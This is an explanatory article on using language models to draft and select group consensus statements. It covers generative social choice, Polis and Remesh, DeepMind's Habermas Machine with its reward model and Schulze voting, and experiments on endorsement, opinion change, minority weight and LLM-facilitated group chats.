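# Using Language Models to Write and Choose Collective Statements: Generative Social Choice and AI-Generated Consensus

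## What problem do machine-written group statements address?

A group statement is a short text that several people can put forward as their common view, such as the recommendation of a citizens' assembly. Since 2022, researchers have built systems in which a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text) writes such statements from opinions that group members type in. Most of these systems also use a model to predict how each member would rate each draft, and then use those predictions to choose among the drafts. One strand of this work is called generative social choice, and the work as a whole draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide.

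### Voting over a fixed list

Social choice theory traditionally starts with a fixed set of alternatives. One of its central questions, according to List's *Social Choice Theory*, is how a group can choose a winner "from a given set of options". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with a typical case in which 21 voters must elect one of four candidates. Each voter has a preference over the four, usually a ranking from best to worst, and a voting rule uses the 21 rankings to determine a winner. One rule counts only first places, another awards points for every rank, and a third compares the candidates two at a time. These rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, and much of the theory is about the properties of different rules.

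A voting rule can only elect an alternative that is on the list. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the 2016 Brexit referendum, which it describes as offering British voters a choice between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union. An arrangement somewhere between the two might have had more support than either, but we can't tell from the ballots because nobody could vote for it. Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's money, gives voters more options, but the outcome is still always an affordable combination of projects that somebody proposed beforehand.

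A longer list of options doesn't solve the problem when the options are texts, because there are too many possible texts to list. Fish and colleagues put the number of English words below a million, and a million choices for each word would give (10⁶)⁵⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, sequences of fifty words. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and their model includes only well-formed statements on the topic. But even if a writer had only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10⁵⁰ texts of fifty words. Eight billion people reading one text a second since the beginning of the universe would have read fewer than 10²⁸.

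No ballot could list every statement a group might make, and voters couldn't judge them all if it did. On an ordinary ballot, voters can only judge alternatives that exist when they vote. If someone writes a promising compromise afterwards, nobody has voted on it, so a procedure that considers it needs another way to find out what people would think of it.

### Polis and Remesh

Opinion polls have the same limitation as ballots. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) traces a development from early polls to online platforms. The polls of the 1930s collected quick answers to fixed questions. Deliberative polls let a sample of citizens discuss the matter first but kept the options fixed. On the online platforms, participants write the options themselves. Two of these platforms, Polis and Remesh, are the immediate background to the work with language models.

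Polis is an open-source web application from 2012. A convener poses a topic and usually supplies some opening statements. Participants see one short statement at a time, respond with agree, disagree or pass, and may add their own statements for others to respond to. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe in *Polis*, the software puts the responses in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and fills each gap with the average response to that statement. It then places the participants on a two-dimensional map and divides them into between two and five opinion groups. To find common ground, it estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares. If there are two groups of equal size, a statement with 95 percent agreement in one and 30 percent in the other has more supporters overall than a statement with 60 percent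 in both, but it scores lower, at 0.285 against 0.36. Taiwan used Polis in this way when deciding how to regulate Uber.

Participants on the Remesh platform, which the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, answer an open question in their own words, vote on other people's answers and choose between pairs of answers. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, looked for answers with support across demographic groups by ranking each answer on its approval in the group that liked it least. In Revel and Pénigaud's example of this principle, an answer approved by 30 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans beats one approved by 80 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans.

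Even these human-written lists are too long for anyone to work through. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with a median of 332 participants and 128 statements. The median number of votes per participant was 32.5, about a quarter of the median number of statements, though moderators keep many statements from being shown. One conversation had 7,378 statements. In the largest, held by the German political movement Aufstehen in 2018, more than 33,000 people cast about two million votes, or roughly sixty each.

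The software decides which statements each participant sees, and it favors those that earlier voters agreed with. Under the formula that Gelauff reconstructs from the source code, a statement that all of its first ten voters agreed with is 121 times as likely to be shown to the next participant as an otherwise equal statement that all ten disagreed with. A statement that does badly with its first voters may therefore get few chances to recover.

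Both platforms therefore estimate votes that nobody cast. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), an account of Remesh sessions with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes how an algorithm fills in the table from a sparse sample of votes. Revel and Pénigaud report that Remesh's method is 75 to 80 percent accurate. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) considers the practice a democratic problem because it attributes to participants attitudes they never agreed to. The practice predates language models, but the objection is stronger when a language model makes the predictions.

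Polis cannot return a statement that nobody submitted. If every contribution on a proposed housing estate is flatly for or flatly against, Polis can only select among those, even if most residents would accept building the estate but keeping the playing field. A project by Konya and colleagues partly addressed this. They had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, summarise the answers with the broadest support and turn them into policy clauses, but the organisers still chose among the clauses by hand. Experts and members of the public helped revise them, and a larger group of the public then voted. Three such policies, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars, drew between 75 and 81 percent support, and each took two weeks and cost about $10,000.

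### Drafting and predicting

A language model can help with both shortcomings of the fixed list. It can draft alternatives that nobody had thought of, and it can estimate what a person would think of a draft from what that person has written. Fish and colleagues design their procedure around two kinds of query to the model, one for each ability.

A participant is a person whose opinion enters the process, and a statement is a short text that could be adopted as a view of the group or of part of it. A participant's utility for a statement is a number measuring how well it captures their view. In their survey on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues asked people to rate statements on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6), and used the rating as the utility.

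A discriminative query takes a participant and a statement and returns the participant's utility for that statement. To answer it, the model uses the participant's free-text answers and ratings of a few example statements to predict how they would rate a statement they have not seen. This lets people express their preferences in ordinary language, which the model converts into utilities.

A generative query returns a new statement. In Fish and colleagues' version, the query takes a set of participants and a number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*-th highest utility within the set is as large as possible. In a small example with three participants and only three possible texts, the participants rate the first text 6, 1 and 1, the second 4, 4 and 1, and the third 3, 3 and 3. With *r* = 1 the query returns the first text, because its highest rating is 6. With *r* = 2 it returns the second,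 because its second-highest rating is 4. With *r* = 3 it returns the third, because its lowest rating is 3. The number *r* thus sets how many people the statement has to please. The real query ranges over every possible text, so it is much harder to answer.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses less demanding queries. Its generative query draws a statement at random from a fixed distribution, such as a model's responses to a given prompt. Its discriminative queries ask which of two statements a participant prefers, or which in a set the participant likes least. Drawing a random statement is much easier to implement than finding an optimal one, because a language model does something similar every time it runs.

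Fish and colleagues first prove what the procedure guarantees if an oracle, an imagined device that never errs, answers its queries. They then test how closely a real model matches the oracle. Grossi is wary of real models because nobody can in practice retrace a computation through trillions of parameters, so nobody can justify its result to a participant who asks. Where much is at stake, Grossi would tend to prefer a simpler algorithm, even if it did the job somewhat less well. This worry seems more serious for prediction than for drafting, because people can read a draft and vote it down but may never see the predicted rating that stands in for their vote.

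### One statement or several

Some systems return a single statement for everyone. For example, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine generates candidate statements and picks one by a simulated vote. Other systems return a slate, a short list of statements meant to represent different parts of a population. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) stresses that the statements on a slate may contradict one another.

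Suppose that sixty people in a town want a street closed to cars and forty want it open. A slate of five statements could give three to the first camp and two to the second, each as blunt as its supporters like. The council would see how opinion is divided and would still have to decide. A single statement has to propose something both camps can accept, perhaps closure at weekends, and if no such proposal exists, it will be vague or one-sided. Chooi and colleagues point out that a slate can represent minorities fairly even if its individual statements contain no common ground. With a single statement, protecting a minority means restricting what the text may say.

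Either product can neglect some participants, and the theory uses coalitions to check for this. A coalition is any set of participants, whether or not they know each other or share an age, a party or a neighbourhood. The forty motorists form a coalition, and so do any seventeen residents from both camps who want a cycle lane. Polis and Remesh look for agreement across groups that the software or the organisers have defined in advance, so they can miss a set of people who cut across those groups.

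### Listing and searching

The promise of these methods is, roughly, that nobody has to go through all the alternatives any more. That can mean two things, and the evidence for them is very different.

Fish and colleagues' procedure does not require anyone to write down the alternatives. Its only inputs are the participants and the desired length of the slate, and it gets information about statements and utilities only through queries.

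Using a language model to write statements does not remove the need to search the alternatives for a good one. The generative query of Fish and colleagues asks for the best statement among all possible statements, so the search through the entire space of texts still has to happen inside the query. An oracle is assumed to complete this search, but a language model returns one text, with no evidence that a better one does not exist. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) criticises the method for prompting a model to maximise an objective and assuming that the response does so.

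When statements are drawn at random, it is possible to work out how many draws the search needs. Chooi and colleagues use ε for how far a statement may fall short of their standard for common ground. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, about 1/ε draws are enough to include an acceptable statement, but identifying it takes about 1/ε². If ε is 0.1, those are on the order of ten and a hundred draws. Both numbers are far smaller than 10⁵⁰, but somebody still has to compare the drafts, and the standard itself depends on the distribution the drafts come from.

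### From 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write a single consensus statement for a group, and used other models to predict how much each member would endorse it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls that system a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. In June 2023 *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* proposed adding language models to Polis for tasks such as summarising conversations and predicting votes. In September Fish and colleagues released the first version of their paper, which included the slate and the two queries, and in November Konya and colleagues published their policy experiments.

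The Habermas Machine appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2024. Much of the theoretical work since then has aimed to weaken the assumptions or extend the guarantees. In May 2025, Boehmer and colleagues allowed for queries that return imperfect answers and for a limit on the slate's total length. A proposal from October 2025 would build fairness into the writing of a single statement, word by word. In March 2026, Chooi and colleagues gave a guarantee for single statements that holds against a practically unlimited supply of alternatives.

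## How does the Habermas Machine write and choose a statement?

In the Habermas Machine, one language model drafts a batch of statements from participants' written opinions. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these predictions to pick a winner before participants read any of the drafts. Researchers at DeepMind built most of this system in 2022, but with a different method for picking the winner.

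### The 2022 system

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) started with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task. The participants were 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads, and the model used the group's opinions to write possible consensus statements. The participants then gave these statements separate ratings from 1 to 7 for agreement and quality.

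For each statement it returned, the finished system wrote sixteen drafts and chose one using a reward model, a second version of Chinchilla with an extra layer that outputs a number. The reward model took the question, one participant's opinion and one draft, and scored how much that participant was likely to agree with the draft. Each draft got a score for each of the five participants. A welfare function, a type of formula from economics, then combined each draft's five scores into one number, and the system returned the draft with the highest number.

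Let u₁, …, uₙ be the scores that the *n* participants are predicted to give a draft. The utilitarian version of the formula takes their average:

W = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n

The worst-off version takes the lowest score, a quantity also known as egalitarian welfare:

W = min(u₁, …, uₙ)

Bakker and colleagues call this version Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arrangements that do best by their worst-off member. Both versions belong to one family:

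W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0, the formula gives the average score. As α grows, low scores weigh more heavily, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. The formula is undefined at α = 1, where the geometric mean (the *n*-th root of the product of the scores) replaces it.

Suppose the predicted scores are 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 for one draft and 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 for another. The utilitarian version picks the first, with an average of 5.8 against 4.8. The worst-off version picks the second, because its lowest score is 4 rather than 1. The second also has the higher geometric mean, but only by 4.78 to 4.74.

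All these formulas treat one person's 5 as equal to another person's 5. Bakker and colleagues say they assume this for simplicity. The assumption is doubtful even when people give the ratings themselves, since some people often give 7s and others rarely go above 5.

Another problem is that predicted scores may not be comparable between people. The reward model learned to predict which of two statements a person preferred, using pairs that the same person had rated. Adding ten points to all of one participant's scores would leave those predictions unchanged, so the training objective doesn't put different people's scores on a common scale. This error wouldn't change which draft has the highest average, because every draft's average would rise equally, but it could change which has the highest minimum, because the participant with the inflated scores would rarely have the lowest one.

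In practice, the choice of formula made little difference. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate statements chosen by the average, the geometric mean and the minimum of their predicted ratings, and no formula reliably did best on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only clear difference was that statements chosen to maximize the average received a higher minimum rating than statements chosen to maximize the minimum. Bakker and colleagues suspect that choosing by the average already helps the least satisfied member. But an imprecise reward model or sixteen very similar drafts could also explain the result.

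Groups preferred the model's statements to those from an ordinary prompted Chinchilla in more than 70 percent of comparisons. Participants also preferred the best of three model statements to the best opinion from another member of their group 65 percent of the time, but the members had not written those opinions as compromises. In 41 percent of cases where a question had divided a group, everyone in the group agreed, if only mildly, with at least one statement.

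To test whether the model got such ratings by writing pleasant generalities that suit any group, Bakker and colleagues sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group. The members whose opinions were left out agreed less with the resulting statements, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. The model was therefore using the particular opinions it received.

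### From opinions to a revised statement

The Habermas Machine keeps the drafting model and the reward model but replaces the welfare function with an election. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with groups of about five people, who spent roughly fifteen minutes on each question. Participants don't talk to one another. Like a mediator, the system takes each person's views separately and then proposes a statement to the whole group.

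Each participant first has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The drafting model generates sixteen drafts from the question and all the opinions. The reward model then predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, using only one participant's opinion at a time. The system runs a simulated election with these predicted rankings as ballots, counts them by the Schulze method and keeps the winning draft.

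The participants need several statements to choose from, so the system repeats the whole procedure with fresh drafts. It runs the procedure four times in all, according to *habermas machine*, an online explainer that draws on the paper's supplement. The *Science* paper gives sixteen drafts per simulated election, which makes 64 in total, and the participants read only the four winners. A later essay by Tessler and colleagues gives 32 drafts per election as an example.

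The participants rate and rank the statements, and the Schulze method again picks a winner, this time from real ballots. Each participant then writes a critique of the winning statement. The drafting model receives the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement, and writes new drafts. The system runs simulated elections among these drafts, using the reward model, which now takes into account each person's critique as well as their opinion. The participants vote on the winners of these elections, and then each says whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one.

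The explainer reproduces a session on whether voting should be compulsory. The statement that won the first vote was mostly against compulsion and included a proposal none of the participants had made, that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout. The revisions changed only details, and one participant still disagreed with the majority at the end.

### Training the two models

The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. The drafting model, with 70 billion parameters, and the reward model, with 1.4 billion, are both versions of Chinchilla.

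Participants rated the quality of the drafting model's statements, and the researchers trained the model to produce statements like those with an average rating above 5 out of 7. They did this three times, with new participants and about 5,000 examples each time, according to *habermas machine*. Bakker and colleagues had used much the same method in 2022. They filtered by quality rather than agreement because they wanted the drafts to keep expressing different positions for the reward model to choose between.

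The reward model learned from participants' rankings. If someone ranks four statements, the ranking contains six pairs, each with a preferred statement and a less preferred one. The model gives each statement a score, and a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns the scores r(x) and r(y) of two statements into the probability that the participant prefers x:

P(x preferred to y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

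Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the model until the preferences people expressed become likely under this formula. A large gap between two scores therefore means the model assigns a high probability to the person choosing the higher-scoring statement. It doesn't necessarily mean the person cares much about the difference.

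This specialised training seems to have helped at the time. Tessler and colleagues compared their small, fine-tuned reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer Google model that they gave only instructions. Gemini predicted participants' rankings better than chance but worse than the reward model. This comparison doesn't show how a current model would do. Tessler and colleagues expected fine-tuning a larger model to improve their results further.

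### The Schulze method

Rankings don't record how strongly people prefer one statement to another, so an election that uses them doesn't need to compare one person's scores with another's. But this also means that a strong objection counts no more than a mild one. In the earlier example, four participants prefer the draft with scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and the fifth prefers the other. The first draft wins by four votes to one, even though the fifth participant strongly objects to it. Chooi and colleagues criticise the Schulze method as majoritarian.

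The method, as Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, defines it, starts by comparing the alternatives two at a time. If one of them beats every other, it wins. But sometimes there is no such alternative. Suppose nine people rank three texts:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Six of the nine prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and five prefer C to A. The majorities form a cycle, so every text loses to one of the others.

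The Schulze method deals with this by also counting indirect victories. A beats B and B beats C, so there is a chain from A to C. A chain is as strong as its weakest link. The links here have six and seven votes, so the chain has a strength of six. C beats A directly with five votes, which gives a chain from C to A with a strength of five. A's chain is stronger, so A ranks above C even though it lost their head-to-head comparison.

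The other two pairs work the same way. A beats B directly with strength 6, while the chain from B through C to A has strength 5, because its links have seven and five votes. B beats C directly with strength 7, while the chain from C through A to B has strength 5. The final order is A, B, C, so A wins. This order goes against the narrowest of the three majorities, the five to four for C over A.

Schulze proves that these comparisons of chains can never themselves form a circle, so there is always at least one possible winner, although ties can occur. The number of computational steps grows with the cube of the number of drafts, so sixteen drafts take only a few thousand steps.

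### Duplicate drafts

When a language model answers the same request sixteen times, some of the answers are likely to be very similar. Under many voting rules, these near-duplicates can change the result. Suppose five of nine participants prefer a compromise text and four prefer a rival text, but the model writes the compromise twice in slightly different words. If the rule counts only first places, and three of the five supporters put one version first while two put the other first, the rival wins with four votes.

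Duplicates can also help a text. Suppose the model instead writes the rival text twice, and everyone ranks the copy just below the original. Under a rule that gives two points for first place and one for second, the compromise gets ten points from its five supporters. The original rival text wins with thirteen points, eight from its four supporters and five from the compromise's supporters, who rank it second.

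The Schulze method elects one wording of the compromise in both cases, because five of the nine people prefer it to the rival. Tessler and colleagues chose the method for this property, known as independence of clones. According to the explainer, they also wanted a rule that resists strategic voting. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) states that the Schulze method and Ranked Pairs are the only well-established rules that combine independence of clones with similar properties such as monotonicity, which means that moving a text up someone's ranking can't make it lose.

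Chooi and colleagues point out that this protection covers only exact clones, which every participant treats alike. Near-duplicates that some participants rank differently can still affect the outcome, and a language model is much more likely to produce these than exact clones.

Chooi and colleagues also question whether a rule should ignore repetition. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and the participants see the neutral ones as interchangeable. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins under the Schulze method, however rarely the model produces anything like it. They would let a statement's rarity count against it. This would protect the minority here, but the result would also depend partly on which statements the model tends to write, so the choice of model would need broad acceptance.

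### Which component does most of the work?

Tessler and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove a component of the system to measure how much it contributes. They collected data from 1,692 participants in 349 groups, who completed 1,047 rounds of deliberation. The explainer describes four versions of the system: the full one, one without the simulated election, one without fine-tuning of the drafting model, and the original model with neither. In their later essay, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. In the session on compulsory voting, however, the full system wrote the winning statement in the first vote, but the version without a simulated election won the second.

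The 2022 system had shown a different pattern. In the regression that Bakker and colleagues used to analyse agreement ratings, fine-tuning the drafting model had an effect of 0.40 compared with giving it a few examples in the prompt. Choosing among sixteen drafts added only 0.12. On topics absent from the training data, the two effects were closer, at 0.35 and 0.26. One possible reason for the change is that the later reward model was trained on data from more people (2,473 versus 1,524), although it was also much smaller.

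The ablation can't show that the Schulze method itself caused the improvement, because it removes both the predictions and the voting rule and returns a single draft. The improvement could come almost entirely from predicting what each participant wants, with any reasonable way of combining the predictions. The 2022 comparison of welfare functions, where the formula hardly mattered, makes this more plausible.

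Some evidence suggests that simply generating more drafts does not improve the chosen statement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* tested this with a re-implementation of the Habermas Machine that used Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. It measured egalitarian perplexity, a score computed by a language model that focuses on the worst-served participant, where lower is better. The average was 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with fifty, and the numbers of drafts in between brought no clear improvement. However, no people rated these statements, and the system was not the one that Tessler and colleagues had trained.

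More drafts from the same model may also repeat the same few ideas. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that keeps the Schulze method but takes the drafts from AI agents, one for each participant, instead of one central model. Each agent can read everyone's opinions and may add a statement when it judges that an important position is missing. All the agents then rank the full set of statements, so the ballots are still predictions of what people would choose.

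## Do people accept the Habermas Machine's statements, and does acceptance show agreement?

The Habermas Machine shows a group only the drafts that its reward model predicts the members will like. In 2023 Tessler and colleagues tested its statements on groups of people in seven UK experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of amateur mediators somewhat more than half the time, and groups were a little less divided afterwards. But high ratings alone don't show that a group agrees on what to do, because people may endorse a statement for being well written, fair to both sides, or too vague to object to.

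The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 5,734 when it reports the preference for machine-written statements, but that is the total for the whole project and appears to include the people who supplied training data.

### The machine against human mediators

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The bonuses could raise a mediator's pay by about half. In each round, the other members wrote their opinions and then compared the mediator's statement with the machine's.

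Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, endorsed it more strongly and rated its quality higher. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. But the difference in endorsement remained when the researchers controlled for length.

A separate panel of 155 people judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at conveying the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or was polarizing. The paper's one-page summary still lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages, but the closest support for this is the finding that its statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

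We can't infer much from these results about professional mediators, because the mediators here were ordinary participants who had a few minutes to write one text and couldn't revise it after hearing objections. They still won 44 percent of the comparisons, even though the machine could pick the best of sixteen drafts. But the machine ran on a language model from 2022, and current models write far better, so it would probably win by a wider margin if the experiment were repeated. Tessler and colleagues emphasize speed more than quality, since the machine needed seconds and the mediators needed minutes.

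### First and revised statements

Participants in the three main cohorts, which also supplied the data for the ablations, went through the full procedure, including critiques. In the final choice of each round, they preferred the revised statement to the statement that had first won 68, 64 and 66 percent of the time, respectively.

These figures could be misleading, because people tend to value a result more when they have worked for it, and the participants had just spent several minutes writing critiques. Tessler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everybody wrote critiques, but some of the statements they then ranked came from a version of the machine that had not received the critiques. Participants still ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. They saw both kinds of statement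 at the same stage and after the same effort, so the use of the critiques must have caused the higher rankings.

### Did anyone change their mind?

Before and after the discussions, participants also rated their agreement with a fixed position, such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the two sides:

G = |percentage who agree − percentage who disagree|

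A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous. In the three main cohorts, the average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group raises the score by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to about one such switch in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups in the first cohort rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

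The participants' own reports are consistent with this modest change. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1 percent of rounds and had not changed in 60.3 percent. Yet in 66.6 percent of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. These figures imply that in at least a quarter of rounds, people reported no change of view and still preferred the group's text to their own. Much of the acceptance may therefore come from people who found their existing view in the statement, perhaps in better words.

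Tessler and colleagues tested whether reading other people's opinions was enough to bring groups closer. They had 372 participants in 75 groups rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in these groups did not change, and the difference from the groups that used the machine was statistically significant, so reading alone doesn't explain the machine's effect. The paper's summary calls this a direct, unmediated exchange of views, which sounds like a conversation, but participants only read and rated opinions and wrote no critiques. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the machine compares with five people talking.

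A good compromise statement may bring people's views closer together whoever writes it. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where participants had preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's.

The trials don't show how long the changes lasted, because participants gave their second rating immediately after about an hour of discussion.

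### A representative sample

Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Endorsement was about as high as in the other cohorts, and agreement within groups rose in the same way.

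Because all the groups had the same questions, the researchers could also look for movement across the whole assembly. They found some evidence of it on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
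| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and weaker for the other three. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. Views on Brexit did not change.

Political bias in the language model may have influenced how people's opinions changed. Opinions moved to the left on prisons, asylum and the minimum wage, but they also moved in favour of national pride, which is more often a cause of the right, so the direction of the changes doesn't settle the question. Tessler and colleagues tested for such an influence by checking whether groups whose statements leaned more towards "agree" than their members' opinions did were also more likely to move towards "agree". They found no significant relationship, but the test covered only about 125 discussions and could have missed a modest effect.

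The assembly also had no reported comparison group that discussed the same questions without the machine, so some of the movement might have come from thinking about prisons for a quarter of an hour and writing down an opinion. Real citizens' assemblies usually also hear from experts and study the facts, and this one did neither.

### How much did minorities count?

A statement could win high average ratings by repeating the majority's view. To find out whether the machine did this, Tessler and colleagues used a model to convert every opinion and statement into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

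They then embedded two short answers to each question, one in favor ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and one against. The line between these two points serves as a scale from no to yes, and each text's score is the point on the line nearest to it. The scores of participants' opinions correlated at 0.64 with the ratings the same people had given the position beforehand. The scores therefore account for about 41 percent of the variation in the ratings, which makes them informative but fairly rough.

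The last step estimates how strongly each side pulled the group statement towards itself. In simplified form, let M be the average score of the majority's opinions, m the average score of the minority's, and s the score of the statement:

s = w × m + (1 − w) × M

The number w is the minority's weight. For example, if the majority averages 0.8 and the minority 0.2 on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), w is 0 for a statement that scores 0.8 and 0.5 for one that scores 0.5. The actual analysis estimates weights for the individual opinions across many groups and adds up the minority's weights.

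On average, 29 percent of a group's members were in the minority. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, exactly proportional to their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. In the example, the statement's score would fall from about 0.63 to 0.58, a small shift towards the minority's position.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the critiques cause this step. In their explanation, the first statement leans towards the majority, so the minority has more to object to, and the new drafts come closer to meeting its objections. This is plausible, but the analysis compares only the statements' positions before and after, and doesn't trace the change to anyone's critique. The experiment that withheld the critiques from one version of the machine would allow a direct test. If the explanation is right, the minority's weight should rise only in the statements written using the critiques.

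A statement can score in the middle of the scale because it proposes a real compromise, lists the arguments of both sides or avoids taking a position. Tessler and colleagues call the statements compromises because 96 percent of them scored between the most extreme opinions in their group, but an evasive statement would also score in that range.

The statements moved towards the minority and gave it slightly more than its share, but participants on balance moved towards the majority. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority, so repeated exposure doesn't seem to be the cause. Learning which side was larger can't alone explain the shift either, because participants who read one another's opinions could also learn this, and their groups did not converge.

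### Live facilitation with money at stake

The statements in the UK experiments had no practical consequences, and the participants never spoke to one another. Two later experiments used a language model to facilitate live group chats, with money riding on the outcome. The groups had to make a decision instead of producing a statement, so these experiments don't test the Habermas Machine itself, but they do show how an AI intermediary can affect a group whose members are talking to one another.

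In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three discuss how to divide money among three charities. Each member proposed a division before and after a five-minute group chat. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the final proposals and gave more weight to groups whose members agreed. The first study, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, compared having no facilitator, a facilitator that mainly summarised the discussion, and one that asked questions and stepped in when it detected a problem such as premature agreement.

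Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. There may have been little room for it to rise, since the median group in the first round already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its discussion. The rules also rewarded agreement, so groups had a reason to seek it even without a facilitator. Participants nevertheless clearly preferred having one.

The facilitators did change where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators made unusual proposals look more official by repeating them. They had not planned this analysis, and the effect was on particular charities, with no general pattern across all nine. Still, this shift matters for any system that people judge by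 approval or agreement, because neither measure would have revealed it.

Parisi and colleagues also describe an "illusion of inclusion". Many participants said that the facilitator made sure everyone was heard, but members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before, and people wrote slightly fewer messages (14 per discussion, down from 15). "Illusion" may be too strong a word, because someone whose point the facilitator repeats to the group may well have been heard better without writing more messages, and a count of messages doesn't measure that.

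Facilitation had a much larger effect in a task with a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. For each candidate, all three members saw the same four pieces of information, and each member saw two more that the others could not see. Each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could find the best one only by pooling what its members knew. The members earned a bonus if all three chose correctly.

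The facilitator did not know which candidate was best. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be settling too quickly. With the facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 percent) unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6 percent) without it. The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

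Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, which may explain some of this gain, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with private facilitators did just as well as groups with a shared facilitator, even though only the shared-facilitator groups revealed significantly more hidden information about the best candidate than groups without a facilitator. So better pooling of information is probably only part of the explanation.

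The two experiments differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but it seems reasonable that a facilitator has more to contribute when members hold facts that the others lack than when they only have to agree on how to divide money. Political questions usually involve both missing facts and conflicting values. The Habermas Machine was built mainly to deal with conflicting values. It cannot check facts, so if the opinions it receives are ill-informed, its statement may be too.

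### Is agreement the right aim?

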